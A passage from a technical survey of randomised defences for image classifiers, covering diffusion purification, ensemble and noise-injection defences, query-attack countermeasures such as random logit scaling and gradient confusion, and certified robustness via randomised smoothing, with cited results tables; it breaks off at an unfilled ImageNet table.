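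A majority vote over several purified copies restored some robustness against norm-bounded changes. Kassis and colleagues defeated the vote too, using smooth changes that shift neighbouring pixels together and are harder for a denoiser to remove. Their attack has a different threat model because the changes are limited by how similar the picture looks, not by an 8/255 budget. *TARO* (2026) confirms that standard diffusion purifiers have 0.0% accuracy under this attack. It also presents a purifier that does substantially better, but the test covered only 64 images.

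Researchers disagree about whether averaging is the best way to attack purification. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that a global average can combine gradients that point in different directions, and that the attack should concentrate on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues found that this refinement weakened the attack once the gradients were correct, and traced some of the earlier results to an error in DiffHammer's code. Testers therefore need to make sure the gradient is correct before trying such refinements.

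Some newer papers repeat the old mistake of testing with weak attacks. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds more noise at the frequencies where attacks tend to concentrate, and reports 92.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under standard AutoAttack. It also claims first place on RobustBench, whose rules exclude random defences. In the same AutoAttack test, DiffPure's accuracy falls only from 86.52% to 85.35%. The classifier differs from the one Lee and Kim used, but an attack that hardly affects DiffPure is probably too weak to show much about its successor. *MANI-Pure* also reports a test using PGD with averaging, but with only ten steps and ten draws.

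Restoring an image may still give some real protection. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested compression networks, which discard detail and then rebuild the picture. These networks are deterministic, so random gradients can't explain any protection they give. On ImageNet, with a perturbation size of 8/255, one such network kept 8.60% accuracy when it rebuilt the picture plainly and 21.18% when it filled in realistic detail. Räber and colleagues tried several attacks designed for the defence, including one that used a second network trained to imitate the compression and supply better gradients. Realistic detail seems to help, though most of the accuracy is still lost.

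### Many noisy resolutions at once

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It shrinks the image to several sizes, adds noise to each copy, enlarges the copies and adds more noise. A single network processes the stack of copies, and small classifiers attached to several of its layers each give scores.

A rule called CrossMax combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across layers from all of that class's scores. It returns the third-highest remaining value for each class, so one or two badly fooled layers can't determine the result.

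Encouragingly, the defence did well under AutoAttack without any adversarial training, and its gradients looked meaningful. When an attacker started from a blank image and altered it towards "cat", with no limit on the size of the changes, the result had cat-like features, as happens with networks that really are robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model with the official code and attacked it with a series of known techniques. Each row below adds to the PGD attack above it:

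| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With up to 100 draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10. Adversarial images built on the simplified copy also fooled the real defence, so CrossMax had made these images harder for the attack to find but had not eliminated them. Each result comes from 100 test images, but a 50-point drop is far too large to be due to chance.

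A test of the attack would have exposed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with one trained so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failure to find adversarial examples can't support a claim that none exist.

Their own first version had an error in the other direction. It ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's budget from the output of the previous attack, so the total change could reach ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and the corrected code saves the finished images and checks them with a separate program. This precaution would suit any attack with several stages.

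### Making the gradients disagree

Averaging works because the gradients from different random draws have something in common. Two recent defences try to remove that common part.

DRIFT, by Guesmi and Shafique, places four small filters in front of a finished classifier and picks one at random for each prediction. The filters are trained networks, unlike a bilateral filter. Their training penalises the squared cosine between gradients that pass through different filters. The cosine is 1 for two gradients in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For a vision transformer on ImageNet at 4/255, the penalty raised accuracy under PGD with averaging from 8.47% to 56.74%.

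Guesmi and Shafique prove, under some assumptions, that a perturbation made for one filter rarely works on another if the two filters' gradients point in different directions. But an attacker can target all four filters at once. If the four gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, a step along their sum raises the loss for every filter at half the rate of a step designed for that filter alone, so the attack is slower but still possible.

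The main results used five random draws per step. With four filters, five draws miss at least one of them 77% of the time. At 20 draws the chance is about 1%, and accuracy in a separate test fell accordingly:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

The obvious attack is to add up the gradients through the four filters. This gives the exact average and takes fewer passes than five random draws. Guesmi and Shafique do not report this attack, but they do report attacks that combine averaging with BPDA. These were weaker than averaging alone (64.17% compared with 56.74%), which is unsurprising because the filters already have usable gradients and BPDA replaces them with wrong ones.

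DIGN, by Ye and colleagues, uses Gaussian noise instead of four filters, so an attacker can't list every case. It starts from an adversarially trained network and freezes all its weights. Before each activation function, it inserts an adapter, a tiny network that takes one number u and returns a correction f(u), so that the activation becomes

ReLU(u + f(u))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Every channel of the network has its own adapter, and together they increase the number of parameters by about 6%. Training adjusts only the adapters, on images with noise of σ = 0.1 and on adversarial examples averaged over four draws. For the finished system, Ye and colleagues add 50 passes of the bilateral filter after the noise. Each prediction uses a single draw.

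These are the results for a WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10, with 20 draws per step wherever the model is random:

| Version | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 82.19% | 46.99% |
| DIGN without the filter, noise off | 81.90% | 37.38% |
| DIGN without the filter, noise on | 82.97% | 69.99% |
| DIGN with the filter | 82.31% | 76.11% |

The final figure is above the RobustBench record, even though the network is far smaller and was trained without extra images. But with the noise off, the adapted network is almost ten points less robust than the original. So the whole gain depends on drawing noise at prediction time, as it did for parametric noise injection on most networks.

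The gain could still be real. An attacker has to choose one perturbation before the noise is drawn, and if every draw needs a different perturbation, no single choice works well. But when gradients differ between draws, a single perturbation that works well is also hard to find, even if one exists.

Ye and colleagues measured how much the gradients disagreed on the unfiltered model, using 32 draws for each of 100 images. The mean cosine between two gradients for the same image was 0.00095, compared with 0.429 for the original network with only noise added.

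From this we can estimate how many draws an attacker needs. Suppose every gradient has the same length ℓ, and let c be the mean cosine. The average product of two independent gradients equals the squared length of the true average gradient, so that squared length is cℓ². The rest of ℓ², which is (1 − c)ℓ², is the variance V. The squared error after K draws is V/K, as for any EOT attack, and it equals the squared signal when

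(1 − c)ℓ²/K = cℓ², or K = (1 − c)/c

K is about 1,050 when c = 0.00095 and 1.3 when c = 0.429. With 20 draws, the error in DIGN's estimated gradient is about seven times as long as the gradient. That factor is a rough estimate because gradient lengths vary and c differs between images. A long attack also averages over its successive steps, so the error may matter less over 100 steps with 20 draws each.

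The unfiltered model's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 74.90% with 5 draws to 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. By the same calculation, the cosine between the estimated and the true average gradient is about 0.07 at 5 draws, 0.17 at 30 and 0.7 at 1,050. The tests therefore stopped well before the attack had a good estimate of the gradient, and accuracy would probably have kept falling with more draws.

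With the filter, accuracy falls only slightly, from 80.49% with 5 draws to 79.67% with 30. Ye and colleagues interpret this as greater stability under stronger attacks. It could also mean that the filter makes the gradient so uninformative that 30 draws are no more useful than 5. They did not report cosines for the filtered model and tested only one L-infinity budget, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

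Ye and colleagues also ran two attacks that don't rely on averaged exact gradients. Square, with 20 draws per score and up to 5,000 queries, left accuracy at 75.69%. A version of TABPDA, which leaves out the noise and treats the filter as if it returned its input unchanged, left it at 75.81%. Because both figures are close to the AutoAttack result, they count them as support for the defence.

PGD with exact gradients and 20 draws left accuracy at 79.57%. An attack without gradients and one with deliberately simplified gradients each lowered it by nearly four points more, with accuracy averaged over 16 fresh predictions per image in all three cases. This looks like a warning, because PGD should do more damage than either of them on a network with useful gradients.

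The best next test would be transfer attacks from other models, which the appendix doesn't include. One set of images should be made by attacking the original frozen network, and another by attacking DIGN with the noise off, where AutoAttack already succeeds on most images. If those images also fool the complete system, the noise was only making them harder for attacks to find, as CrossMax did. TABPDA is partly a test of this kind, but it uses 20 steps and a crude gradient, and Ye and colleagues don't report how often its images fooled the noise-free model.

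A direct attack with enough draws is also practical. Attacking 100 images for 100 steps, with 1,000 draws per step, takes ten million forward and backward passes. Ye and colleagues report 1.4 milliseconds for one prediction on an H100 graphics processor. If a forward and backward pass together take three times as long, the attack would finish in about half a day, even one image at a time. If accuracy stayed near 76% under this attack and the transfer attacks, DIGN would be the first noise defence to beat adversarial training by a wide margin, but the signs of masking make a large fall in accuracy more likely.

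## Does noise stop an attacker who can only send queries?

Gradient attacks need the model's weights. A company that offers a classifier over the internet keeps its weights private, so an outsider can only send in images and read the answers. Defending with noise is easier in this setting because the noise doesn't have to eliminate adversarial examples. It only has to make finding one take more queries than an attacker can send.

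An attacker's options depend on what the service returns. If it returns a score for each class, the attacker can use a score-based attack, which measures how small changes to the image affect the scores. If it returns only the winning label, the attacker can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it towards the original while the label stays wrong. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches on a substitute model and sends the target only the finished image. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) collects 59 attacks of these types. Researchers usually allow a query attack 1,000 or 10,000 queries per image.

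### How scores guide the search

Square attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, is the usual test. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe the L-infinity version as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, adding or subtracting the full budget at random in each stripe and colour channel.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each channel, move every value in the square to the upper or the lower edge of the budget.
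3. Send the image and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.
4. Keep the square if the margin is the lowest so far, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first square covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, the squares are 7 pixels wide at first, 5 after ten steps, 3 after 200 and 1 after 2,000. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran the attack on an ordinary ResNet-18 at a budget of 12.75/255. The attack fooled the network on every image, after 115 queries on average.

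Finite-difference attacks estimate the gradient instead. They add a small random probe μu to the image, where u is a list of standard normal numbers, and see how far the margin f moves:

estimated gradient = average over u of [ (f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ ] · u

The estimate points along u if the margin rises and in the opposite direction if it falls. One probe gives little information about 3,072 dimensions, so an attack such as NES averages the estimates from several probes (30 per step in the CIFAR-10 tests of Dashtbani and colleagues) before it changes the image.

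### The signal and the noise

Both methods compare two margins that differ only slightly. Suppose the service adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every image it receives. Near one image, the margin is roughly linear, with a gradient of length G. The attacker's probe changes the margin by a random amount with standard deviation μG. The noise shifts each of the two readings by νG, so their difference is off by √2·νG. The ratio of noise to signal is √2·ν/μ, whatever the gradient or the number of pixels, and the chance that the difference has the wrong sign is

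(1/π) · arctan(√2·ν/μ)

For ν = 0.02, or about five steps on the 0–255 scale, this gives:

| Size of the probe, μ | Noise divided by signal | Chance of the wrong sign | Repeats per reading until noise equals signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28 | 49% | 800 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 39% | 8 |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 16% | 1 |

An ordinary user hardly notices the same noise. For an image with a margin of 0.8 and a gradient of length 5, the noise shifts the margin by about 0.1, so changing the label would take a shift of eight standard deviations. An attacker's probe of 0.001 changes the margin by only 0.005, which is far too little to detect when the error is 0.14.

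The table also shows two ways for the attacker to respond. The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers, which is EOT without gradients, or use a larger probe. A larger probe needs no extra queries but measures the slope less accurately, because the margin is not really linear.

Noise further hinders Square attack because the algorithm stores the lowest margin it has seen and never rechecks it. One reading that is too low by chance can make it reject good squares for a long time. The squares are also small late in the search, and changing one pixel produces only a seventh of the Euclidean length of the change made by the first 7-by-7 square.

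### Noise on the input and in the hidden layers

Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that even a little noise neutralised most query attacks. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that this overestimates the protection from small noise, because the attacker can enlarge the probe. When noise and probe both had size 0.01, the NES attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10. But a larger probe can also weaken the attack. On ImageNet, raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

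Qin and colleagues' own defence adds noise to each query, and they recommend fine-tuning the network on noisy images first so that it tolerates more noise. They let the attacker choose the best probe size and average over 1, 5 or 10 repeats. These are their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 queries and a budget of 0.05:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Square attack fails | NES fails |
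|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 11.6% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning and noise, ν = 0.05 | 92.4% | 37.8% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 49.9% | 80.7% |
| Adversarial training and noise, ν = 0.05 | 87.4% | 73.0% | 84.2% |

Adding small noise to an ordinary network gives little protection against a well-tuned attack, and adversarial training alone does better than an ordinary network with or without noise. The noise is most useful when combined with adversarial training, where it lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy against Square attack by 23 points.

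How many extra queries an attacker needs for averaging depends on the attack. With a probe of 0.001, NES succeeded on 51.6% of CIFAR-10 images without averaging. Ten repeats and a tenfold query budget raised this to 65.8%, but the average successful attack went from 1,448 queries to 5,763. For Square attack, ten repeats raised success from 69.9% to 87.9% within the same budget of 10,000 queries, and successful attacks needed fewer queries than before (223 compared with 380).

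Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added noise to the activations of a hidden layer instead of the input. Their theorem gives the same arctangent rule, but with the noise-to-signal ratio multiplied by the length of the margin's gradient at that layer divided by its length at the input. A designer can therefore look for a layer where noise disturbs the margin a lot on images with a wide margin, so that few labels change. They also found that this gradient ratio grows as an image moves towards an adversarial one.

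The advantage of feature noise over input noise varies with the network. When the noise lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 2 points, a VGG19 kept 58.4% accuracy with feature noise and 27.1% with input noise under 10,000 queries of Square attack. A vision transformer kept 67.9% and 67.6%. When the attacker averaged ten answers per step, still within 10,000 queries, the VGG19's accuracy fell to 23.1% with feature noise and 3.2% with input noise.

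### Scaling the scores at random

Random Logit Scaling, a defence by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the raw scores by one positive random number, drawn anew for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. This keeps the classes in the same order, so unlike input or feature noise, it cannot change the label, and clean accuracy stays the same.

Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 2 in raw score. The probabilities are then 88% and 12%, a margin of 0.76. A square that helps the attacker reduces the lead to 1.9 and the margin to 0.74. The random factor m hides this change because it can move the reported margin anywhere from 0.46 (m = 0.5) to almost exactly 1 (m = 10).

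Published averages of queries per success are a misleading measure of the price, because they leave out the images on which the attack failed. Imagine an attacker who needs any adversarial image, gives up after 1,000 queries and moves on to the next picture. If the attack succeeds on a share s of images, each success costs its own queries plus 1,000·(1 − s)/s for the failures. The third column below applies this to Dashtbani and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the success rate when Square attack averages several answers per step, with up to 10,000 queries:

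| Defence | Success within 1,000 queries | Queries per success, with failures | Averaging 10 | Averaging 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 76.1% | 480 | 82.7% | 97.0% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 65.4% | 670 | 74.2% | 94.9% |
| Noise on the raw scores | 62.2% | 720 | 69.9% | 87.2% |
| Feature noise | 61.7% | 730 | 71.6% | 84.9% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 51.3% | 1,060 | 55.5% | 62.5% |
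| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 44.5% | 1,300 | 42.5% | 75.7% |

An attack on the undefended model took 115 queries, and these defences multiply that by 4 to 11 if the attacker doesn't average answers. When the attacker averages ten answers per step, attacks reach roughly 80% success against input noise and 70% against noise on the scores or features, but only 43–55% against random scaling. At 25 answers per step, the widest range for m did worst of the three that Dashtbani and colleagues tried, and the successful attacks took only 889 queries on average. Their argument that a wider range forces the attacker to average more is therefore true only up to a point.

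A better attack may need no averaging. Square attack could minimise the ratio in AutoAttack's DLR loss instead of the margin. This ratio is the correct class's lead divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest raw scores, so the random factor cancels out, and it reaches zero exactly when the label changes. The threat model of Dashtbani and colleagues allows this attack, since their attacker knows how the defence works and sees the scaled raw scores, but their adaptive tests use averaging instead. A service that returns only probabilities is a little safer, because the attacker has to take logarithms first and a very large m rounds some probabilities to zero.

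The defence also makes the scores less useful to honest users. When m ranges from 0.5 to 1,000, it is below 10 in only 1% of queries, so the service nearly always reports close to 100% confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points.

### A fixed bias instead of noise

If each answer has a random error with variance V and a fixed error b, the average of K answers has an expected squared error of

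b² + V/K

Averaging the scores from repeated queries removes random noise but not a fixed error. If a defence always returns the same wrong scores for the same image, an attacker gains nothing by sending that image again. *ADS-C* (2026), which protects classifiers against copying, argues for a deterministic change to the outputs for the same reason.

An attacker may still be able to predict a fixed error. An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), bends the margin into a wave, so that on some stretches an improvement looks like a setback. The attacker can get around this by reversing direction whenever progress stops. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, used this method to cut AAA's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%, and Dashtbani and colleagues used a similar attack to raise the success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. The attack still needed many queries, at 2,946 per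 success compared with 115 for plain Square attack.

Fu and colleagues' replacement cuts the margin scale into intervals of length τ and maps each true margin to an upper or a lower branch, one rising and one falling. The defence works only while its settings stay secret, because the branches don't overlap. An attacker who knows the settings can tell which branch a reading belongs to, although Fu and colleagues say that the attacker can't. With τ = 8 and a dividing line at 2.4, as in their illustration, a true margin of 5 becomes 2.4 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.9. Any reading below 2.4 must come from the lower branch, so the attacker computes (2.4 − 0.9)/0.3 and recovers the 5.

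The gradient confusion defence avoids this weakness by basing the bias on the model's own gradients, which the attacker doesn't have. For each query, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, compute how the raw scores respond to the input. They then look for probabilities that keep the winning class and stay fairly close to the true ones, but make the margin the attacker sees slope in a different direction from the real margin. If the two slopes differ by an angle θ, the scores mislead the attacker about whether a very small random step helped with probability θ/180°. At 90° the scores are no better than guessing, and above 90° they mislead the attacker more often than not.

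On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, Square attack with 1,000 queries succeeded on 30.7% of images with the defence, compared with 47.3% under random scaling and 99.4% without a defence. The measured angles, which averaged 25° to 28° on CIFAR-10, look too small to explain this. At those angles, the attacker would misjudge a step only about 15% of the time, and a step along the slope the attacker sees would still lower the true margin at about 90% of the best rate. The successful attacks took just 11 queries on average, so most of them probably came from the starting stripes and the first few squares, after which the search got stuck. One possible reason is that the defence solves a separate optimisation problem for each image, so the reported scores may jump between neighbouring images. Averaging over slightly different images might smooth out such jumps, but repeating the same image cannot.

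Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on a vision transformer for ImageNet, again with 1,000 queries:

| Defence | Averaging 10 answers | Reversing direction when stuck | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Neither attack was designed for gradient confusion, and averaging identical answers wastes nine queries in ten. Plain Square attack did better than both, at 33.8%. With that result included, gradient confusion leads random scaling by only 2.4 points on 1,000 images, too little to settle which is stronger. The test also stopped at 1,000 queries, and averaging only starts to help against random scaling beyond that. The argument about bias is sound, but it shows only that one attack is useless.

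Gradient confusion also distorts the scores more than competing defences do. On ImageNet, it moves an average of 29 percentage points of probability between classes, compared with about 16 for random scaling. It makes each prediction take about 15% longer.

### Getting around the scores

An attacker can ignore the scores and use only the label, so a defence that distorts only the scores can't force an attacker to make more queries than a label-only attack needs. Dashtbani and colleagues put that number in the thousands, compared with dozens for score-based attacks on an undefended model. Nguyen and colleagues found that one label-only attack, RayS, did more damage than the score-based attacks they tried, with or without a defence. Input and feature noise have an advantage over score-only defences because they can also change the label near the decision boundary. Against SignFlip, another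 label-only attack, the VGG19 kept 86.0% accuracy with input noise and 76.5% with feature noise, but only 5.7% with AAA, slightly less than with no defence.

Substitute models can reduce the number of queries further. Random scaling and gradient confusion never change the top-scoring class, so any image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one, and an adversarial image that transfers needs only one query. Qin and colleagues left transfer attacks out of their tests, arguing that an outsider rarely has the training data to build a good substitute. But an imperfect substitute can still guide the search. Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks guided this way were the most query-efficient.

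If the weights leak, the attacker can run PGD offline on the network without its defence. For an ordinary network behind random scaling or gradient confusion, robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budget is then close to 0%, and the attack needs one query per image. Input and feature noise would still be active when the service processes the image, but the attacker can use EOT against that noise without querying the service.

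## When can noise give a proven guarantee?

A failed attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove a lower bound. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, which yields a distance within which no change to the image can alter the answer, whatever the attacker knows. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues derived the first such guarantee from differential privacy, a theory about hiding individual records in data. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the largest distance that this kind of vote can guarantee, and their version is still the standard one.

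### The vote and the radius

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + ξ) = c ), with each entry of ξ drawn from N(0, σ²)

This definition covers all possible draws of the noise, so g always gives the same answer for the same image. Suppose f returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

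R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from the flat-boundary formula. R is the certified radius. If f labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" at σ = 0.25, the worst case is that the other 1% all have the same label. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so R = 0.125 × 4.65, or 0.58. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is more than RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5. The noise itself is about 13.9 long, 24 times the radius it certifies.

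The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may be a huge network, have useless gradients or even be random. Gradient masking can't inflate the result because the proof uses only the votes.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

The proof is short when there are two classes. We know only that the classifier f outputs "cat" in some region A, and that a noisy copy of the image x lands in A with probability p. When the attacker shifts x by δ, its noisy copies all shift by δ too. We need to find the smallest share of the shifted copies that could still land in A.

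Imagine building the worst possible A point by point. Each point z uses up some of the probability p, in proportion to the density of the original cloud there. It also keeps some votes for "cat" after the move, in proportion to the density of the moved cloud. The worst region therefore consists of the points where the moved density is lowest relative to the original density. For Gaussian noise, this ratio is

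exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst A is therefore everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which is a half-space. The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test between two hypotheses.

By the flat-boundary formula, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x for A to catch a share p of the copies. After the move, the boundary is ‖δ‖ closer, and the share that lands in A is

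Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, the guaranteed share of "cat" votes falls from 99% to 88% at a distance of 0.29, 63% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.58. "Cat" wins as long as the share is above one half, that is, when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). This distance is guaranteed because the flat boundary is the worst case here, whereas Ford and colleagues used it as an approximation.

With more than two classes, the same argument limits how fast the runner-up's share can grow, and R is the distance at which it could equal the top class's share.

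Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because f might be that half-space. Real networks are not half-spaces, so many images are safe beyond their certified radius R. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a form of PGD, they found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) narrows the gap between certified and observed robustness with less cautious confidence intervals and limits on how fast the network's output can change.

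### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label. New copies are necessary because the first 100 favour whichever label happened to do well among them.
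3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A. The method for computing the bound ensures that it exceeds the true value with a probability of at most α, usually 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

For a bound of 0.99, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must agree. If all of them agree, p_A could still be slightly below 1. A class with probability p wins n times out of n with probability pⁿ, so the bound is the p for which pⁿ = α:

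p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 3.8

The radius therefore can't exceed 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25, even if f gives the same answer everywhere. The limit is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 4.3σ with a million, so each tenfold increase in computation adds only about half a σ. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) still uses this procedure, with 100 copies for the selection, 10,000 for the estimate and α at 0.1%.

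*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. It favours networks whose output can change only at a limited rate, which gives a guarantee without sampling. The objection to the error rate is fair, since 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. The objection about samples is weaker, because with 100,000 copies, lowering α to one in a million reduces the limit only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and the radius in the example still rounds to 0.58.

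Certification is slow. On a 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image, or about 42 hours for the whole test set, and 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. A service that needs only the label can take a vote over 100 noisy copies of the image, which took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) certifies nearly ten times as fast by calculating how the noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. This method is less general than the original theorem, which holds for any classifier, and its guarantee presumably depends on how good the approximation is.

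### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on images with added Gaussian noise, using the same σ as in the vote. This gave a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, meaning that 49% of test images got the correct label and a radius of at least 0.5.

Hadi Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, attacking the smoothed classifier instead of the base one. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) changed the loss to penalise the network both for misclassifying a noisy image and for giving a different output when an attacker alters the image but the noise stays the same. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.435 from 60.8% to 62.6%, but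 lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 78.8%.

The third method needs no training. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) puts a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier. The diffusion model's input is the same mixture of image and noise as in purification, with α here meaning the mixing proportion, not the error allowance. Dividing that mixture by √α gives the image plus noise with a standard deviation of √((1 − α)/α). The defender picks the α that makes this equal to σ, multiplies the noisy copy by √α, removes the noise in a single step and classifies the result. This method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71% at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best.

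Attacks with better gradients lowered DiffPure's measured robustness, but they can't lower these certificates. The denoiser is part of f in the theorem, so the guarantee already covers any attack on the denoiser within the radius.

Later work has tried to improve both parts. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that denoised images differ systematically from the natural images the classifier learned from, and gets larger certificates by training the classifier to handle the difference. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) points out that removing the noise in more steps may not help, because the extra steps add randomness, which can spread the votes over more classes.

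### A different noise level for each image

Increasing σ allows a larger radius but makes more images unrecognisable. The best σ also differs between images, so one might try several values for each image and keep the one that gives the largest radius.

Choosing σ separately for each image breaks the proof, which assumes the same σ for the original and the altered image. Suppose the rule picks σ = 0.25 for an image and certifies the label "cat" within a radius of 0.58. An attacker moves the image by 0.1, and the rule picks σ = 1.0 for the new image. The certificate guarantees only that a vote with σ = 0.25 would still return "cat", but the system now votes with σ = 1.0, which may return "dog". Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* that some published methods had this flaw. One repair was to store every certified region and reuse its σ for later images inside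 it, but then a prediction depends on which images the system has seen before.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proved that the noise level σ may vary as long as it is constant within the certified region. To guarantee this, the method chooses σ with a smoothed classifier too. A first network classifies noisy copies of the image, and the vote selects a σ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. This gives a radius R_σ within which the choice can't change. An ordinary smoothed classifier then uses the chosen σ to predict the label and gives a radius R_c for it. The final radius is the smaller of the two, so if R_σ is 0.40 and R_c is 0.58, the certified radius is 0.40.

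Each stage may fail with a probability of 0.05%, so the total probability of failure stays within 0.1% even if the failures are related. Splitting the allowance has almost no effect on the radius, which falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one of Sun and colleagues' examples with σ = 1. They also had the proofs checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

The tables below give certified accuracies from their tests, which used 10,000 noisy copies per image. The fixed-noise rows use the diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues without further training. Multiscale is an earlier method by Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin that picks the largest σ at which it can certify an image. Multiscale and Dual Randomized Smoothing include some fine-tuning.

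| CIFAR-10, L2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

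| ImageNet, L2 radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
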